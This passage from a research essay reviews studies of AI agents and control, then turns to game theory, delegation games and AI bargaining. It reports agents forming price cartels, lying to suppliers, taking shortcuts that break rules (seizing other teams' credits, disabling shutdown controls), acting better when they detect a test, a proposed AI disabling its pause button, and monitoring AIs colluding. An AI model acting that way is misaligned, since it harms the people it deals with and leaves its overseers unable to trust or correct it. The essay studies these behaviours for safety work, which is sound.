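A newer round had a different result. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted in September, covers four Arena games in which nobody colluded. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The three models had also run machines alone, six times each, which gives a comparison with and without rivals:

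| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three earned between 12 and 27 percent less with rivals nearby, so they could have gained from a cartel, but they didn't form one. Four games are a small sample, and the opponents had changed as well as Opus. A model needs a willing partner to keep a cartel going, but thirty refusals are hard to explain by a lack of opportunity.

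The restraint was also narrow. In a solo run, Opus 5.5 reduced each price it had paid by about a fifth and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

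Much of this deception occurred with no rival present. It brought in money, which was what the agents were scored on. Opus 5.5 no longer fixed prices, as Opus 5 had, but it still lied to suppliers, so peaceful behaviour towards competitors is weak evidence of how a model will treat everyone else.

### Shortcuts without a rival

Tests with one agent are easier to control because no opponent's choices affect the comparison. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can reduce usage and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's required approval. Other shortcuts involve disabling a shutdown control or using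 somebody else's privileged account.

Every task came in eight versions, and every model attempted each version three times, for 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 percent. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 66.3 percent of these cases, and three tasks accounted for 84.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The reported differences between versions correspond to these counts, each out of 210 runs:

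| What changed | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after |
|---|---|---|
| The official route no longer works | 4 | 37 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | 4 | 17 |
| The rules are vague | 4 | 14 |
| The prompt calls the task critical | 4 | 4 |
| The critical task also becomes a matter of survival | 4 | 3 |
| The permitted shortcut becomes useless | 17 | 1 |

The last row is the best evidence of the agents' motives. Both versions allowed the shortcut, but agents almost stopped taking it when it no longer helped. If they had wanted control for its own sake, they should have kept taking it. In the first row, obeying the rules meant failing at the task, and most agents still obeyed. With the official route blocked, GPT-5.5 reported that the team was short of credits and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team.

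Dramatic language made no difference here, although the scenarios in which GPT-5.2 turned aggressive were full of it. The two results are compatible if GPT-5.2 turned aggressive because it had no other options left. A player who is behind at the deadline is in much the same position as an agent whose official procedure has stopped working. This explanation is tentative because the results come from different models and tasks, but researchers could test it by keeping Payne's alarming text and removing the deadline.

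Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reviewed the records of the 86 cases. In 83, the shortcut clearly served the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy before breaking it. With the official route blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 repeated runs. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to four of 18, and providing an approved way to report the obstacle worked equally well.

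These agents took resources from other teams that could not respond, so the study tests rule-breaking more than domination. It also covers short tasks and records the agents' actions rather than their goals. But it separates causes much better than the experiments with rivals do, because it changes one thing at a time.

### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so one might expect it to produce a tendency to seek useful means. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for this tendency in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practised on problems, such as mathematics and coding, where a program can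 check the result.

At 16 points in this process, the model responded to the same 76 prompts about matters such as evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed instrumental reasoning of this kind:

| Stage | Responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 of 76 (25.0%) |
| After learning from preferences | 29 of 76 (38.2%) |
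| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 of 76 (46.1%) |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 of 76 (11.8%) |

The rate rose early and then fell to less than half its starting level. Between the first row and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing such responses and 3 started to. If the later training had no effect, we would expect a split at least that uneven about 2 percent of the time. In a preliminary comparison with a larger model of the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 percent.

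A study that compared only the start and end of training would have missed the peak, and a developer who stopped at step 200 would have released a worse model. The peak is also the least certain part of the curve. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 percent of responses there, compared with 88 percent at the end. The length limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) could also affect the results, because reinforcement learning often teaches models to reason at greater length, and a longer answer might be cut off before it reaches anything incriminating.

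This result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always increases instrumental behaviour. It is weaker evidence about competition. In the repeated games described earlier, agents learned to exploit others by training against opponents they could exploit, but the mathematics problems used in this training contained no other agents.

### Four explanations for an aggressive result

Suppose a language model attacks, cheats or betrays a rival. It may have calculated that this serves its goal, imitated a character from human writing, obeyed a prompt that called for competition, or acquired a motive for control in training. These can overlap, since a model can imitate a character who calculates. Different experiments would separate them:

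| Explanation | What to change | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated means | Make control useless and leave the rest alone | The aggression disappears |
| Imitation | Tell a different story with the same rules and payoffs | The behaviour follows the story |
| Obedience | Change the instructions and keep the payoffs | The behaviour follows the instructions |
| Trained motive | Compare the same model before and after training, with control useless | The aggression appears after training and persists |

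Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran the first variation with single agents, and the result favours calculation. Masumori and Ikegami came close to running it with rivals when they added food, but they also changed the number of agents and the length of the game. A cleaner test would keep the two hungry agents and make killing yield no energy. To run the test in Payne's game, the scoring rule would have to make territory worthless or let both sides gain from peace.

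Masumori and Ikegami themselves propose that the survival instinct comes from imitation, because human writing is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. Their "game" sentence changes the story only slightly. It may have reduced attacks by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A fuller test would describe the same choices as, say, moving numbers between two accounts.

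Payne considered using states that don't resemble Cold War powers, but decided that this would answer a different question. He argues that the historical setting can't explain the results, since three models with the same briefing behaved in three different ways. That shows the briefing didn't determine everything, but the models could still have been playing the roles it gave them, each in its own way. Some of this imitation is visible in what the models wrote. The briefing described one of the leaders as deciding by intuition "with bravado", and Gemini, in that role, described its own style as "intuitive with bravado". Similarly, Payne treats talk of a closing window of opportunity as support for theories about rising powers, but Claude attributed the phrase to the scenario in its reasoning.

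Obedience matters most as an explanation in the Arena, where the models' mission was to earn more than the others. Telling them instead to earn as much as they can, with the same machines and the same street, would show how much of the undercutting came from the instruction to beat the others. The solo runs can't show this, because they remove the rivals as well as that instruction. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did vary the rules for single agents, and found that agents took more shortcuts when the rules permitted them or were vague. Obedience can't fully explain the starvation test, where the prompt set no goal, though agents may have taken the list of actions as a hint about what the experimenters expected.

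The OLMo-3 study follows one model through training, which is the right design for finding a trained motive, but the setting is wrong because it tests the model alone and on prompts where control would often be useful. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) conjectures, about a larger model, that models learn bad behaviour if training rewards it, and then find ways to justify it to themselves. Outsiders can't check this without access to the training. Even if it is correct, the model could have learned either a motive for control or just a habit that was once rewarded, like the agents that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone.

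Training can also produce restraint. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 held back because its training rewarded answers that people rated as harmless, although he can't rule out other causes. If so, the training raised the model's threshold for using force but didn't stop it from using force altogether. Even in its most extreme choices, GPT-5.2 stopped short of all-out war and tried to confine its strikes to military targets.

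### When the model knows it is a test

Both aggression and restraint are harder to interpret if the model recognises the experiment. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 ran its simulated vending machine in November. The model recalled details from the paper behind the benchmark. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it thought customers' complaints were exam questions. It was partly right, because the benchmark does include dishonest and failing suppliers. The model placed only small orders and finished twelfth. An observer who saw only its cautious trading might have concluded that it had modest ambitions.

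peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly in a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line, which stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerns one environment with no rivals.

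More than one model has this problem. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's audits of its own models, which used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test, and this affected a real choice. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, the model that turned down cartels about thirty times. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

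The September games don't show that Opus 5.5 refused to collude because it suspected a test. Agents also don't always behave better when they know they are being observed. The totals in *Instrumental Choices* imply that agents took six shortcuts in 210 runs when the task mentioned monitoring, compared with four when it did not. But those models were older, and reviewers found clear signs in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts that the agent suspected a test.

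An Arena experiment could check this by adding peralice's line to half the games and comparing how often the models form cartels. It would also need some games that don't look like traps. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring, the model exploited the flaw.

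## Designing AI systems that must cooperate

A firm that builds delivery robots can't wait until researchers agree on how often capable agents seek control. Before the first delivery it has to decide how much to protect its robot from rivals that might lock it out of the charger. The simplest rule is to guard if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that another agent will try to take control, *L* is the loss if it does, and *C* is the cost of guarding. If a lockout would lose the firm $2,000 in missed deliveries and a guard costs $50, the firm should guard when *p* is above 2.5 percent. If the loss were a million times the cost, a chance of just over one in a million would be enough.

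The rule assumes that a guard prevents the whole loss and has no effect on what the rival does. To drop both assumptions, let *p*₀ and *L*₀ be the probability and the loss without a guard, and *p*₁ and *L*₁ the same quantities with one. Guarding is then worthwhile if

*p*₀*L*₀ − *p*₁*L*₁ > *C*

Suppose the chance of a lockout is 5 percent without a guard, for an expected loss of $100. The guard costs $50 and limits the damage from a lockout to $500. If the chance stays at 5 percent, the expected loss falls to $25, and the total with the guard is $75. But if the guard alarms the rival and the chance rises to 15 percent, the total is $125, which is more than the firm would expect to lose without a guard. The two options cost the same if the chance rises to 10 percent.

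As in the security dilemma, a defensive measure alarms a rival when it could also be used to attack. In the first section's stag hunt, a rival will share if it thinks the chance of our robot sharing is above one third. A rival that puts the chance at 60 percent will therefore share. If it then sees our robot copy the charger's administrator code and lowers its estimate to 30 percent, it will try to lock our robot out.

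### How cautious should a designer be?

The best argument for caution is that designers can later remove an unnecessary safeguard, but would find it harder to undo domination, which is lasting by definition. Even rare attempts to take control become likely over many tasks. An agent that tries in one task out of a thousand has a 63 percent chance of trying at least once in a thousand tasks. Good behaviour in tests offers only limited reassurance, since some models behave better when they recognise a test.

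The argument against designing for caution is that cautious systems miss out on the gains from cooperation. Suppose that each night a robot can either charge elsewhere, for a payoff of 2, or share a charger with a rival. Sharing yields 3, unless the rival locks the robot out, which happens with probability *q* and leaves it with 0. The expected payoff from sharing is therefore 3(1 − *q*), which is more than 2 as long as *q* is below one third. If *q* is 5 percent, a robot that refuses to share loses an average of 0.85 a night.

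Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied a similar trade-off with eight small programs that play a prisoner's dilemma. Each program receives partial information about which opponent it faces. It cooperates only if it is sufficiently confident that the opponent is one it would cooperate with, and the confidence it requires is its level of caution. Transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. When the information concerned how programs behave, full cooperation became possible at these levels:

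| Caution | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 |

With caution at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but every simulated population ended up cooperating fully when it was 0.48. These figures depend on the eight programs, but they suggest that a slight increase in caution could end cooperation unless transparency also increases.

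An agent can sometimes defend itself and still cooperate. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the language model Kimi K2 write programs that could read an opponent's code, and revise its programs after each round. They told some agents to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, others to deceive when it helped, and others only to maximise their payoff. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' previous programs, and their opponents exploited them only moderately. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive ones were both stable, but in a game about collecting coins, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over.

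### Failures that a guard doesn't prevent

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as the vending-machine agents did when they fixed prices. Guarding against agents controlling one another addresses only part of the problem of conflict, and the openness that helps agents avoid conflict can also help them collude.

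Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Applied to the robots, they might look like this:

| Risk factor | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Neither robot knows how badly the other needs to charge |
| Network effects | One robot's faulty map spreads to every robot that copies it |
| Selection pressures | Firms copy the robot that delivers most, even if it cheats, unless sanctions outweigh what it gains |
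| Destabilising dynamics | Each robot resets the code whenever the other does |
| Commitment and trust | A robot can't make a believable promise about tomorrow's slot |
| Emergent agency | Robots that are harmless alone block a rival's street together |
| Multi-agent security | An outsider tricks one robot into revealing the code |

Automatic defenses can add to the instability. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but made it worse. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses when interacting systems exceed set limits. If two robots were retaliating against each other, a pause would also give their owners time to find out whether either had meant to attack.

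### Delegation games

The robots act for different firms, so a designer needs to know whether a bad result comes from a robot that disobeys its owner or from robots that can't work together. Sourbut and colleagues call such situations delegation games. The owners are the principals, the machines are the agents, and only the agents act. Four measures describe how well things are going:

| Measure | Question | How to calculate it |
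|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | Does the agent want what its principal wants? | Put both sets of preferences on a common scale and measure how far apart they are |
| Individual capability | How well does the agent pursue its own preferences? | Find where its payoff lies between the worst and best it could get, given what the others do |
| Collective alignment | Do the agents want the same things as one another? | Measure how far each agent's preferences are from the group's average payoff |
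| Collective capability | How well do the agents overcome their differences? | Find how far they get from their worst equilibrium towards the best average payoff available |

In the robots' prisoner's dilemma, each robot's payoffs are also its firm's payoffs, so individual alignment is 1. Each robot chooses its best response, so individual capability is also 1. But the robots lock each other out and get 1 each, when sharing would have given them 3 each. Collective capability is 0. It would be one half if they averaged 2, and 1 if they always shared.

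The firms lose 2 here, on a scale from 0 to 5, although each robot does exactly what its owner would want. If the payoffs were 101, 100, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the firms would lose 99 on a scale from 0 to 101. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to the full scale even when every principal controls its agent perfectly.

Agents that want nearly the same thing can still fail to cooperate. Suppose two robots each name a whole number of charging hours between 2 and 100. Both get the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the robot that named the higher one gives two of its hours to the other. Their interests almost coincide, since both do well when both numbers are high. But if one names 100, the other gains by naming 99, and the same reasoning applies at 99, 98 and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Game theorists call this the traveller's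 dilemma.

High collective capability can't make up for poor individual alignment. For example, two delivery robots that both prefer to stay parked could share a charger perfectly and still make no deliveries.

Even if all the agents are aligned and capable, their principals may not get the highest total payoff. Suppose two robots, each acting for a firm, can agree on a deal worth 3 to each firm or on one worth 4 to firm A and 1 to firm B. Robot A has the same preferences as its firm but expresses them in numbers three times as large. The robots maximise the sum of their own numbers, which is 9 + 3 = 12 for the equal deal and 12 + 1 = 13 for the unequal one. They therefore choose the unequal deal, which gives the firms a total of 5 instead of 6. Checking each agent's alignment separately doesn't reveal this problem, because tripling all of an agent's payoffs leaves its preferences unchanged.

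Sourbut and colleagues combine these effects in an upper limit on the principals' loss. If the agents make no mistakes of their own and use the same scale as their principals, it comes to:

average loss ≤ misalignment term + (1 − collective capability) × (best average payoff − worst equilibrium average)

For the robots' prisoner's dilemma, this is 0 + 1 × (3 − 1) = 2, which is what the firms lose. Individual mistakes add another term, which is often small, but in some games slight irrationality can take agents from the best possible result almost to the worst.

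In simulations with randomly generated games, the principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures. Sourbut and colleagues also found that alignment was much easier to estimate from limited data than capability. To judge an agent's capability, an observer has to know what would have happened if it had acted differently.

This framework applies whether or not control is a base drive. If a robot wants control for its own sake and its owner doesn't, individual alignment is low. If the robot wants control only as a means, the problem may show up in the collective measures instead. But the framework can miss domination. The modeller has to list the possible actions, and may leave out a robot's ability to change the charger's code. The framework also uses the average payoff to rank outcomes. If locking out a sharing rival were worth 7 instead of 5, the average would be 3.5, more than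 the 3 from sharing, and one robot dominating the other would count as the best outcome. A designer worried about domination would have to use a welfare measure that gives more weight to whoever has least.

### An AI whose goal is human power

Another approach is to change what the AI wants. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham propose making people's power the AI's objective. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and the AI doesn't try to guess which goals people actually have. It calculates its objective in five steps:

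1. It lists events that a person might want to bring about.
2. For each event, it estimates the probability *V* that the person would succeed, allowing for habits, mistakes and other people's behaviour.
3. It squares these probabilities and adds them up to get *X*. The person's power is log₂ *X*, measured in bits.
4. It adds up 1/*X* for everyone, raises the sum to a power slightly above 1, and tries to keep the result low.
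5. It adds the results over time, giving later moments somewhat less weight.

Someone who can choose either of two outcomes with certainty has an *X* of 2, or 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different results, has four possible outcomes, each with a probability of 1/2 if they pick the toss that can produce it. Squaring these probabilities and adding them gives an *X* of 4 × 1/4 = 1, or 0 bits, so the AI prefers to give people options they can rely on.

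Adding up 1/*X* protects people who have little power. If two people have two options each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the AI left one person with only one option, that person's term alone would be 1, so no gain to the other could make up for it. The protection is weaker in larger groups. If three people had two options each, and the AI left one person with only one option but gave the others ten each, the sum would fall from 1.5 to 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, which the AI would count as an improvement. A bystander could therefore still lose out, as in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, even though this objective includes everyone.

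The maximisation is "soft" because the AI usually, but not always, picks the better action. This lets it explore and limits the damage if the formula has left out something important. With the setting used in the experiment, the AI would still have about a 3 percent chance of choosing an action with twice the expected penalty of the only alternative.

Heitzig and Potham work out what such an AI would do in several simple situations. It would make commitments, such as labelling its buttons and then following the labels, because it models people as preparing for the worst action it hasn't ruled out. It would limit the number of options it offers, since people make more mistakes when they have too many. The formula gives an optimum of about six options for a person with a rationality parameter of 2. The AI would sometimes ask for confirmation, and in one model with a 10 percent human error rate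 it would ask twice before obeying. It would usually divide resources equally.

They also trained a simulated robot on a small grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, although it didn't know where the person wanted to go. There was only one person, so the experiment didn't test how the robot would choose between people.

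Heitzig and Potham acknowledge several ways the objective could go wrong. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would lead them to a worse result. It might become more powerful than people without aiming to, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. If it had a pause button and a destroy button, it would generally disable the destroy button, because it couldn't help anyone once destroyed. If it considered itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button too. An AI that overestimated its helpfulness would therefore resist correction when people most needed to correct it.

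The proposal addresses control as an instrumental goal, the first reading of "base drive". Since most goals give an AI some reason to gain power, the proposal substitutes a goal that penalises taking power from people. But this AI would still have an instrumental reason to seek control, because it has to keep running to empower anyone. If training makes an AI want control for its own sake, the formula no longer describes what the AI wants, so it doesn't protect people. And if capable systems don't tend to seek control, the objective could make matters worse by giving an AI a reason to manage people's power and to disable buttons that it would otherwise have left alone.

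### Programs that read each other

Designers can also make the agents' promises credible without changing their goals. Legal rights for AIs would rely on courts to enforce those promises, but software may not need them. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who submit computer programs that can read one another. In the robots' case, each would submit a program that shares if the other robot's program is identical to it and otherwise attempts a lockout.

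If both firms submit this program, each gets 3. A firm that submits anything else faces a lockout attempt and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Cooperation is an equilibrium even if the robots meet only once.

Tennenholtz also proved a version of the folk theorem for games played only once. Program equilibria can produce the same wide range of payoffs as repeated play, including the lopsided deal in which A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. Credible promises can therefore lead to an unfair bargain as well as a fair one.

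The program is also fragile. One extra blank line in firm B's version would make both robots attempt a lockout. A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy the move it finds, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that has a small chance of cooperating without simulating at each step, so the chain eventually ends. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows that simulation can't achieve everything Tennenholtz's programs can unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

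Programs can also look for proofs about each other. Duclaux and colleagues compare a cautious program, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, with a trusting one, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect:

| | Cautious opponent | Trusting opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious program** | Both cooperate | The cautious program defects and the trusting one cooperates |
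| **Trusting program** | The trusting program cooperates and the cautious one defects | Both defect |

Two cautious programs cooperate even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, explains why. If a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. A proof that the cautious programs cooperate would make them cooperate, so the proof exists, and they find it if they can search long enough. Likewise, a proof that the trusting programs defect would make them defect, so that proof exists too.

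When agents can read each other completely, they can still cooperate even if they expect the worst, while expecting the best can lead both to defect. This fits the earlier result that programs with a caution level of 1 cooperate only at full transparency.

Modern AI systems are far from this ideal. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked language models whether short game-playing programs would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperated. The best model they tested in 2025 was right about 88 percent of the time. A neural network is much harder to read than a short program. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if both players can change what they do without changing what the other sees, reading programs adds no new equilibrium outcomes, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. They point out that an AI that can tell a test from real use is in a similar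 position, because it can behave well in the test and differently elsewhere.

Program equilibrium doesn't depend on either reading of "base drive" because it makes defection unprofitable. Suppose designers assume that robots want control only as a means, but one robot values it for its own sake. A rival running Tennenholtz's program would still resist being locked out, so the robot would stop sharing only if the attempt itself gave it more than 2 units of extra payoff.

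It would be dangerous to assume that cooperation between AIs is always good. Duclaux and colleagues focus mainly on AIs that monitor each other, where cooperation can mean that neither reports the other. In that case, a designer may want the AIs to know less about each other.

### The danger of committing too early

Tennenholtz's players submit their programs at the same time, but real agents also have to decide when to commit. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni 2026, Center on Long-Term Risk) divides bargaining into two phases. In the first, each agent can make commitments, open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. The second begins once each agent knows which program the other has committed to. The programs then make demands, and if they lock in incompatible ones, each carries out its plan for that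 case.

A program's demands can depend on what it learns, so agents don't have to choose between making a fixed demand and surrendering. In DiGiovanni's example, one agent demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree.

But being first can be tempting. Suppose each robot can commit to demanding 70 percent of the night on the charger, or wait. If only one commits, the other settles for 30 percent. If both wait, they split the night equally. If both commit, they fight, and each ends up with the equivalent of 10 percent. With a probability *q* that the rival commits, a robot can expect these percentages:

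Committing: 70(1 − *q*) + 10*q* = 70 − 60*q*

Waiting: 50(1 − *q*) + 30*q* = 50 − 20*q*

A robot does better by committing if the other robot commits with probability below one half. When each robot commits with probability one half, neither can gain by changing. They then fight a quarter of the time and average 40 percent each, less than the 50 percent each would get if both waited.

DiGiovanni suggests making partial commitments early, such as to impartial bargaining rules, and choosing a specific program only after the agents have learned more. An agent might also close its information channel so that a rival can't influence it by committing first. But if both agents do this, they may both fail to learn the other's demand in time. The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information, and it does not estimate how often bargaining would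 fail.

Commitments can also limit the damage when demands clash. In a comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a reader imagines two sides that each commit to taking 51 percent. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the remaining 49 percent, plus half a point for every point its own final share falls below 51. Both end up with 47 percent, so the clash destroys 6 percent of the total. The losses grow quickly with larger demands. Under the same rule, each side would end up with 20 percent if both demanded 60, and with nothing if both demanded two thirds.

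Hammond and colleagues include threats, extortion and mistaken commitments among the dangers of agents being able to commit. They propose research on limiting this ability and on keeping people involved. But an agent that these measures stop from committing to a threat may also be unable to commit to a peace treaty.

The bargaining model doesn't need control to be a base drive either, because a robot that wants only charging time still has a reason to commit first. Expecting an attack is a reason to attack in the stag hunt, but here a designer who thinks the rival is more likely than not to commit should have the robot wait and, if necessary, accept 30 percent. If every designer but one reasoned this way, the remaining firm could take 70 percent by committing first, even if no robot had started with any wish to control the others.
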